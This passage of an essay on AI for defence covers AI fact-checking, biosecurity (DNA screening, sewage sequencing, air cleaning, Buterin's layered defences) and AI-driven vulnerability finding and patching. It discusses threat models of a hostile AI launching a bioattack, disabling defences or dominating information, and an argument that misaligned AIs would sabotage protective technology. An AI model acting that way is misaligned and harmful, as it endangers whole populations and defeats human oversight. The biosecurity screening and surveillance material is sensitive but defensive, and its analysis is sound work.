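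Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on the platform for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage was smaller among strong partisans, especially on the right. It was large for posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content.

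Even so, X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker think timing explains at least part of this. Their system received a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes get fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

These ratings measure whether people like a note, not whether it is true. X's AI writer has the same weakness because its developers trained one of its models on what people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but the study predates the AI writers.

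Raters' time is now a serious constraint. X also lets an AI draft a note and revise it as volunteers comment. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions made these notes more helpful, yet only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% by humans alone. The typical collaborative note had only five raters. Indicator describes research showing that note writing and rating both declined in the three months after Grok arrived on X. If people ask Grok instead of volunteering, fewer will be left to rate AI-written notes.

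Public notes also miss most of the posts people question. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's main sample carried a displayed note. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming that questioned posts were accurate, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear. A personal guard can tell the teacher that a post is true without waiting for strangers to agree.

### Missing answers, shared errors and unread reasons

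Some questions have no answer to look up. The teacher can learn from evidence how likely the tablet is to harm her, but not whether better sleep is worth a small risk. Auditing is likewise of little use in Dai's optimized conversation, because the disputed steps are philosophical. With breaking news, the evidence may not exist yet. An honest guard then has to express uncertainty, which can also mislead people. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them. The result is weak because only two headlines fell into this group, but it is a reason to give a probability and explain it rather than just express doubt.

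Errors also spread from one source to another. Suppose the guard finds five web pages that each report a study linking the tablet to dementia, but hasn't found the two later studies. If it treats the pages as five separate findings, each tripling the odds that the tablet doubles the risk, it will raise the probability from 10% to 96%. If all five pages describe the same study, the right figure is 25%. Someone who wants to fool the guard can easily produce such pages. Asking several AI models doesn't solve this if they all read the same pages, because their agreement is then much weaker evidence than it appears. The guard has to trace each report to its data before counting it.

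A reader can't do that tracing when the checker doesn't name its sources. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Even when a checker provides links, readers may not open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people clicked on any of an AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

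Warren and colleagues instead put the evidence one click away, in the same window. Their 208 participants judged whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about claims, and most named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when the AI also gave an explanation in words. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the AI more and the evidence if they trusted it less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people did not accept wrong verdicts more often with explanations built on extracts from the evidence than with no explanation. It also warns that more capable models may write misleading explanations that are more persuasive.

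People may also get worse at checking for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. The AI raised their accuracy by about 21 points while they used it. But in the last session, their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower than in the first, because they missed more fakes.

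This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears. Everyone used the AI, so there was no comparison group. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the AI helped, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain part of the larger drop. The 21-point gain also overstates the AI's benefit, because they had removed the six items out of 55 that the AI got wrong.

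How the AI helped may matter. People tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own if their AI had asked guiding questions, and worse if it had given the answer at the start, although these are only correlations. *Beyond AI advice* favours having the person and the AI judge separately and then combining their answers, which also keeps the person in practice. The teacher's guard could ask for her own estimate before showing its 2%, at least when nothing urgent depends on the answer.

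## AI in defence against biological attack

A guard that screens messages and checks claims can't stop a virus from infecting someone, so the weakness that Christiano called human fragility needs its own defences. In one way these are easier to design than defences against persuasion. The guard doesn't have to work out what its principal would think after a week's reflection, because hardly anyone wants to catch a dangerous disease. But these defences also need equipment in laboratories, sewers and buildings, which takes longer to install than software.

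Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, sort biological defences into layers that delay an attack, detect it, withstand it and combat it. These correspond roughly to screening orders for synthetic DNA, sequencing samples to find new pathogens, cleaning indoor air, and making treatments. The principal is usually a whole population rather than one person.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

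Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Before making it, a company can check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with a database of controlled pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is a controlled sequence, a human expert usually reviews the order. Members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026).

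In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that biosecurity screening tools could not reliably recognize hazardous proteins that openly available AI software had redesigned. The team then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work.

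Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, want screening to also predict what a protein would do, whether or not it resembles anything in the database. Working out the function of an arbitrary protein is very hard, but screening only requires checking whether one particular harmful function can be confidently ruled out. They propose training a small AI model for each such function and having an expert review the order whenever the model can't rule the function out. They would start with protein toxins, which scientists understand comparatively well.

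Experts have not yet agreed which functions should trigger a review, and little is known about where the models fail on proteins unlike natural ones. The training data is sensitive, so Abel and colleagues would give the models only to trusted companies and let others submit sequences for checking.

False alarms are a problem here too, since nearly all orders are legitimate. Baum and colleagues warn that rising demand could overwhelm the experts who review flagged orders. Their own system, SecureDNA, screens orders without expert review. It looks for exact matches to short stretches of DNA or protein that occur only in controlled sequences, or in variants that software predicts would still work. Cryptography hides the customer's order from the database and the database's contents from the company. If most companies joined, the system could also check their orders together. Baum and colleagues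 have run it on 67 million letters of DNA from providers in the United States, Europe and China, with very few false alarms.

Exact matching can catch a sequence only if someone has already put it or its variant in the database. Predicting a sequence's function could catch unfamiliar hazards but would send more doubtful cases to experts. Abel and colleagues expect the best systems to combine the two approaches.

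AI developers could also mark the designs their tools produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that puts a watermark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A DNA company that found the mark would learn something about the design's origin, but it could conclude little from a missing mark, because only cooperative developers would add one.

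The slow steps in this layer are mostly legal. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls workable but too narrow. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, whose screening software a government standards agency must verify. The policy also requires machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. It takes full effect in October 2027 and does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

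Only Congress can close that gap. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter calling for a screening law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules, but it has not become law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign companies want to sell to American customers.

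*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the funder Sentinel Bio, sets two goals for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify hazardous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry met both goals, some orders would go unscreened and some screeners would make mistakes. Baum and colleagues add that governments can make any DNA they want themselves, so screening mainly stops the capability from spreading to others.

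### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

Most tests for infection look for one particular pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a patient's blood or a town's sewage, so it can also detect a pathogen nobody has described before. Cooke writes in *Preparing for the unknown* that the technology exists but health systems have deployed it only on a small scale.

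The main difficulty is the number of genetic fragments a laboratory has to read. Suppose, using invented figures, that when one person in 1,000 is infected, one in every 100 million genetic fragments in a city's sewage comes from the virus. A laboratory that needs 100 viral fragments to be confident has to read 10 billion fragments. To detect the virus when only one person in 10,000 is infected, it has to read 100 billion. If infections double every three days, reading ten times as many fragments gives about ten more days of warning. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the real relationship between infections and viral fragments in sewage for 11 human viruses by combining data from four sequencing studies with infection records.

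This work has grown quickly. Kaufman (2026) recalls in *Transcript* first seeing the idea on a list of proposed projects. SecureBio Detection, an American early-warning project, and its partners have since published 1.3 trillion genetic fragments from municipal sewage. Analysing that much data requires software. Conventional programs can match fragments to known organisms, and AI could do more of the harder work of judging whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* (2025), Grimm proposed using advanced AI models to analyse billions of fragments a day.

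AI can't make up for a poor sample, though. McLaren (2026) explains in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that success can depend less on whom one samples than on how much of the sequenced genetic material comes from other microbes instead of viruses. Aircraft sewage can therefore be a poor sample, even though it seems ideal for detecting new pathogens, which long-distance travellers can carry around the world in a day.

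Airport air is another possible source. O'Connor (2026), in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, reports on samples from October 2023 to August 2024. Tests found the virus that causes Covid-19 in 98.3% of them and influenza A in 17.2%. The influenza results closely tracked national clinical data (correlation 0.86). The Covid results did not track other measures significantly, which is not very surprising because a test that is almost always positive can't show much about whether infections are rising. Further sequencing found 30 species of virus, but the methods targeted viruses chosen in advance, so the study doesn't show that air samples would reveal an unknown one.

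Public health agencies still depend mostly on targeted tests, as Matus and Harrison (2026) note in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, an account of their company's open-ended sewage sequencing during the 2026 football World Cup. They sell such services, so they have an interest in the comparison, but targeted tests can miss pathogens they were not designed to detect.

Someone also has to act on a warning. The Center for Health Security (2026) imagines an AI flagging an unfamiliar relative of influenza, found in the sewage of three large cities, as a possible new threat. Officials then have to decide whether to order more samples, warn hospitals or tell the public. The Center warns that without decision rules and trained staff ready beforehand, the technology could become "an expensive data generator." In the earlier example, officials who took ten days to agree on a response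 would use up all the time gained by reading ten times as much.

Sewage monitoring also cannot show which people are infected. It can alert officials to infections in a city so that they can prepare, but Buterin's proposed sensors would alert each infected person, who could then stay away from others. Progress in sewage monitoring is only weak evidence that such sensors will arrive soon.

### Cleaning indoor air

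Air cleaning can protect people from a pathogen that nobody has noticed yet. Ventilation replaces stale air, filters trap particles that carry germs, and ultraviolet light disables germs as they drift past. *My response to AI 2027* presents these measures as valuable because they work passively, so nobody in the room has to recognize a threat or change their behaviour.

They also need very little AI. It could adjust fans and lamps to the number of people in a room, or plan how to refit thousands of different buildings. But people or robots would still have to make, install and power the equipment, and replace worn-out parts.

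In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of a virus is inversely proportional to the rate at which it is removed. If ventilation and natural decay together clear the air twice an hour, adding filters and lamps equivalent to six more clearances an hour raises the total to eight and cuts the concentration to a quarter.

Infections may fall proportionally less than the dose people breathe in. In the Wells-Riley model, a standard model of airborne infection, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−*d*), where *d* is the dose. At a dose of 0.1 the chance is 9.5%, and cutting the dose to a quarter lowers it to 2.5%, almost a four-fold reduction. At a dose of 3, the same cut lowers it only from 95% to 53%. Cleaner air therefore gives a smaller proportional benefit where people need it most, in long, crowded exposures and against the most contagious diseases.

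### Designing and making treatments

AI's most visible contribution to treatment has been in designing proteins. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026), research groups have developed proteins that bind specifically to influenza virus or to the virus that causes Covid-19. Such proteins could become treatments, and could also help detection by capturing a pathogen from a sample so that a test has more of it to detect.

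Before a protein that sticks to a virus can become a medicine, developers have to show that it reaches the right part of the body, works there and does no serious harm, and then make enough of it. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize it until December. Designing the vaccine faster would have saved a few days at most. AI could shorten some of the remaining steps, for example by planning trials or running factories, but trials would still have to last long enough to detect side effects that take, say, six months to appear.

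Buterin hopes for an automatic process that goes from the discovery of a pathogen to instructions for tuning the immune system against it, with treatments that are easy to make locally. This would avoid much of the shipping delay, but people would still need to know that the instructions are safe. His calculation does not rely on this process, as he assumes only a modest general boost to the immune defences of the lungs and airways, which people could have before an attack.

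### Would the layers together stop measles?

In *AI 2027*, an AI kills people with engineered diseases. Buterin replied that several defences together would make this much harder. Better air might cut transmission 4-fold, immediately telling infected people to quarantine might cut it another 3-fold, and boosting immunity another 1.5-fold, which multiplies to an 18-fold reduction. He offers these numbers as rough illustrations and puts the total reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold, with room for improvement.

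Whether this is enough depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, it is around 15 in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower it to about 0.83, so Buterin is right that this would stop measles even without a vaccine. A 10-fold reduction, the lower end of his range, would leave it at about 1.5, and measles would keep spreading.

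The calculation also assumes that the defences are everywhere. Suppose instead that they cover a share *u* of transmission, and the rest happens as before. If the original reproduction number is *R*, the new one is

*R* × (1 − *u* + *u*/18)

If *R* is 15 and half of transmission is covered, the result is about 7.9. The table also gives the result for less contagious diseases, and the coverage that would bring the number down to 1.

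| Original reproduction number | 50% covered | 80% covered | Fully covered | Coverage needed to stop spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 53% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 79% |
| 8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 93% |
| 15 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 99% |

Better equipment hardly helps when coverage is low. If equipment covered half of transmission and blocked all of that half, a disease with a reproduction number of 15 would still have one of 7.5. Filters in every office and school would leave it spreading in homes, buses and bars. For a disease with a reproduction number of 2, blocking a little over half of transmission is enough to stop it. Buterin's defences could therefore end many outbreaks with far less coverage than the worst ones would require.

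The effect of 80% coverage also depends on how the unprotected 20% is distributed. The table applies fairly well if the gaps are spread evenly among well-protected towns, but if they consist of whole cities, a disease will spread there almost as fast as before, whatever the world average. Unprotected homes may matter less than the model implies, because a disease soon runs out of people to infect within a household.

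Multiplying the three factors may give a badly wrong result, because it assumes that each defence removes the same proportion of whatever infections the others leave. If 75 of every 100 infections happened in public buildings and 25 at home, perfect air cleaning in public buildings alone would leave 25 infections, a 4-fold cut. Alerts that send infected people home might leave about 8 infections in public and the same 25 at home, a 3-fold cut. Together, the two would leave 25, a 4-fold cut instead of a 12-fold one, because neither prevents infections at home. Adding the immune boost would make the cut 6-fold, which would leave measles with a reproduction number of 2.5 even with full coverage.

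This is an extreme case, and filters at home would improve the outcome. Defences can also work better in combination. Someone with stronger immunity may fight off the small dose that gets through a filter, even if a larger dose would have infected them.

The 3-fold factor for detection depends on what people do after the alert. If so many people go to work anyway that the factor halves to 1.5, the product falls from 18 to 9, which is too low to stop measles. Some people can't afford to stay at home, and whether governments should compel them to is a separate question.

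Partial coverage works better when different defences protect different places. Suppose each of the three covers half of transmission. If they all cover the same half, a disease with a reproduction number of 2 ends up at 1.06 and slowly grows. If each covers a random half, independently of the others, the result is

2 × (½ + ½ × ¼) × (½ + ½ × ⅓) × (½ + ½ × ⅔) ≈ 0.69

and the outbreak dies out. In practice, wealthy places would probably get all three first, which is the worse arrangement for stopping an outbreak.

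### Threats outside the calculation

Buterin says his biological argument does not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the usual molecules of life, and existing immune defences might not recognize them. He thinks neither threat could give an attacker the sudden, complete victory in *AI 2027*, and that it is easier to see how people could defend against them. He gives no calculation for either.

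The reproduction number also doesn't count the people whom an attacker exposes directly, because it describes only how a disease spreads from person to person. Bringing it below 1 would make an attack end sooner, but many people could die first. Buterin accepts that an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. He hopes mainly that a good chance of partial failure would deter an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar idea for the United States.

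He also sets three conditions for these defences to work. The hostile AI must not control the authorities that run physical security around the world. It must not be able to hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once. And it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. The last condition links these defences to the guards against persuasion, because filters can't protect a population that an AI has persuaded not to install them.

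Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation by a friendly AI of similar ability could defeat any particular attack, such as a bioweapon. But he argues that if every superintelligent AI were misaligned, the only systems able to invent Buterin's protective wearables would have reason to sabotage them. This objection applies less to ordinary filters, which societies can start installing before any superintelligent AI exists.

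### How much AI helps attackers

These defences are needed sooner if AI is already making biological attacks easier. The best public experiment on beginners found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on work with viruses, using a harmless virus. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with certain safety filters turned off.

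Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than these figures suggest. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing.

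The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so finishing the tasks would not have shown that they could carry out a whole project. But they were beginners, and Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not estimate the worst case. Trained scientists may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful questions. The models have also improved a great deal since the trial ended in August 2025. Scharfman and Strahle report that AI now outperforms experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, though the trial is a reason not to assume that high test scores lead to practical success.

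Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a lower risk threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

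These judgments are compatible with the trial because they concern models released more than a year later. They also affect which defences to build first, because DNA screening works best against known hazards, which the lower threshold covers. If a model crossed the higher threshold, a database of known sequences would offer less protection, and people would depend more on open-ended sequencing and clean air, which work even if no one has seen the pathogen before. Clean air takes years to install widely, so starting only after a model crosses the higher threshold would probably be too late.

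## AI in defence of software and infrastructure

Software now helps to run power grids, waterworks and hospitals, so an attacker who breaks into it can harm people without going near them. Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and the laboratories that sequence sewage all need electricity. A hospital can run on generators for a while, but dialysis also needs a steady supply of clean water. People need working communications to call ambulances and to receive warnings to stay at home.

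*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes giving infrastructure its own protective AI. A model trained on a power grid's normal behaviour could detect unfamiliar code running at a substation, or an odd change in voltage, in time to save the equipment. It could then alert an engineer or act by itself. Acting by itself is faster, but if the model disconnects a substation because of a false alarm, it causes the kind of blackout it was meant to prevent. Nouri also points out that small utilities have few technical staff and would need ready-made tools and public support.

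A personal guard needs a secure computer too. An attacker who takes over the retired teacher's phone can switch off her guard or change what it tells her, without having to outwit it. Even a guard on a secure phone relies on other people's software. In 2026 an AI model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website with a forged certificate. A guard that relied on the certificate could have told the teacher that the site was genuine.

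### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm that it is real and serious, write a fix, test it, and get it installed on every machine that runs the software. An attacker only has to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it on an unpatched machine.

On 21 October 2026, the developers of the programming language PHP released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (ABC News, 2026) describes PHP as vital to about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, traced one of them to a 2024 security audit.

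Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that work on fixing the flaw stalled and restarted for months. The flaw seemed less urgent because nobody knew how to use it to run code on someone else's server. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to many add-ons made by other developers, and the few engineers who understood that part of PHP were busy. A review by AI companies in August 2026 finally caused alarm. When the fixes came out, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

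In this case AI seems to have helped most with confirming the danger, but elsewhere it has greatly sped up the search for flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe, almost a fifth of the number of highly severe flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

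AI can also write fixes, though people disagree about how well. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Testing is harder to speed up, because a fix that works on the developer's machine may fail on a customer's unusual setup. Thousands of separate owners then have to install the fix. Flaws that attackers exploit typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating firm Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026.

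### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

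Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Coopersmith (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* how many flaws Anthropic had reported to the maintainers by 22 May and how many had been fixed. The November figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updates from time to time.

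| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. The real backlog is smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some of them will be wrong. Many reports are also recent, and Anthropic may not notice every fix.

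*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a bleaker count by the security company VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this count with the dashboard's 629 fixes. The dashboard's number is the better measure of progress because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain some of its harsh tone, but by either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than reported.

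Much of the delay comes from human review. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce each flaw and write a report, and says this review limits how many flaws it can pass on. Skipping the review moves the work to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that of the 34 reports published so far, the curl project rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

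This looks very different from the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic lists as valid, but that figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer does not plan to fix. Severity ratings are even less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

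Maintainers spend time on every false or exaggerated report, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Cornelißen says his own AI project gives maintainers a reproducible demonstration of each flaw. It has reported 120 flaws, and he says 80% are now fixed, though his project is far smaller than Anthropic's and his own staff do the checking.

Companies fix their own code much faster than volunteers fix open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a model already on general sale to patch over 2,100 flaws. They patched about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source projects. More money and staff could therefore close part of the gap without better models. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work, although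 credits for AI use do not directly add maintainers.

### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from fewer than 700 in 2025.

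VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 of the recorded flaws and knows of only two that attackers have used. It sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if the defence had worked, since attackers have less use for a flaw that people have already fixed. Some of the flaws are also too recent for anyone to know whether attackers will use them.

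For most organizations, known flaws may be a bigger problem than new ones. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about recent attacks in which AI agents used common tools and exploited known weaknesses. These attacks differed from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and low cost. Against such attackers, a waterworks gains more from installing existing fixes than from using AI to find unknown flaws.

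But keeping up with the fixes is becoming harder. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) by Krebs on Security. Customers receive many of these fixes together but still have to check whether the updates break anything.

### When the fix causes the outage

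On 17 November 2026 a classified internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed the PHP alert, after which some systems did not "come back up" as expected. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees that evening. Classified national security work continued, according to a source quoted in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

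*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives explanations for several other large system failures in the same week. Microsoft traced the failure of its email and office services partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and an internal update interrupted Apple's services. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.

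The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them. The NSA outage is the only one whose public explanation involves a security patch, and Microsoft has not said what its network fix was for. The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI-driven patching is already causing widespread disruption. They more strongly support the view that ordinary software changes can stop planes and payments, and faster patching means more such changes.

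Defenders have to weigh the risk that a fix will cause an outage against the risk of an attack while they test it. Suppose a hospital can install a fix today, with a 2% chance of losing its records system for a day, or test it for a week and cut that chance to 0.5%. Testing reduces the risk of an outage by 1.5 percentage points. If a successful attack would do 30 times as much harm as the outage, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of a successful attack during that week is below 0.05%.

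AI can make it more dangerous to delay installing a security patch. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a Google report on criminals who use language models to work out which flaws security patches repair. Attackers can therefore use a published patch to learn how to break into machines that don't have it yet. AI could help a hospital, for example, by shortening the tests it runs before installing a patch. The hospital could also install the patch on a few machines first and keep a way to undo it, so that a bad patch would disable just a few computers for an hour.

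### A weakness in the cryptography itself

Some weaknesses cannot be fixed by patching a single program. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

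Both companies moved their own deadline for adopting those standards up to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance.

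As far as anyone knows, defenders used AI to find this danger before attackers did. Fortunately, the replacement already exists, so the slow part is installing it, which could still take years in equipment not designed to switch algorithms. If any of the weaknesses lets an attacker read encrypted messages, the switch will not protect messages that the attacker has already recorded.

Secrecy gives defenders time, but perhaps not much. Two companies made such discoveries independently, so a third might do the same and not tell anyone. Meanwhile, a small hospital cannot check whether its systems use the weak algorithms and can only follow general advice to move to the new standards.

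### Can finished software favour the defender?

Buterin expects software security to favour defenders eventually. An AI that finds flaws is very dangerous if only attackers have it, but if it is available to everyone, developers can run it on their code before release and fix the flaws it finds. Attackers who use the same tool on the finished product then find little. *My response to AI 2027* adds that programs increasingly run in isolated compartments, so a flaw in one gives an attacker less access to the rest. Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts.

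If a new program has 100 flaws and each search by an AI finds 90% of those that remain, one search leaves 10 flaws, two leave one, and three leave 0.1 on average. The developer can run all three before any attacker sees the program. In its May update, Anthropic similarly expects models like Mythos Preview to make software much safer eventually, but expects the period before then to be risky.

The calculation assumes that each search has the same chance of catching every flaw. But a model may miss the same kinds of flaw every time, and a better model may then find them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, and a few months later Mozilla found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. The first search may have been less thorough, but developers can't assume that code has no flaws just because the current model finds none. They would have to search again with each new model, before attackers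 get an equally capable one.

Mathematical proof offers a way out of the race between attackers and defenders. Developers can sometimes prove that a program never does forbidden things, and a cleverer attacker can't find an exception to a correct proof. But the proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down. Buterin accepts that flaws will persist where human intentions are complicated, and in unimportant software that nobody bothers to secure. He thinks neither exception applies to whether an attacker can gain root access (full control) to "the thing keeping us alive".

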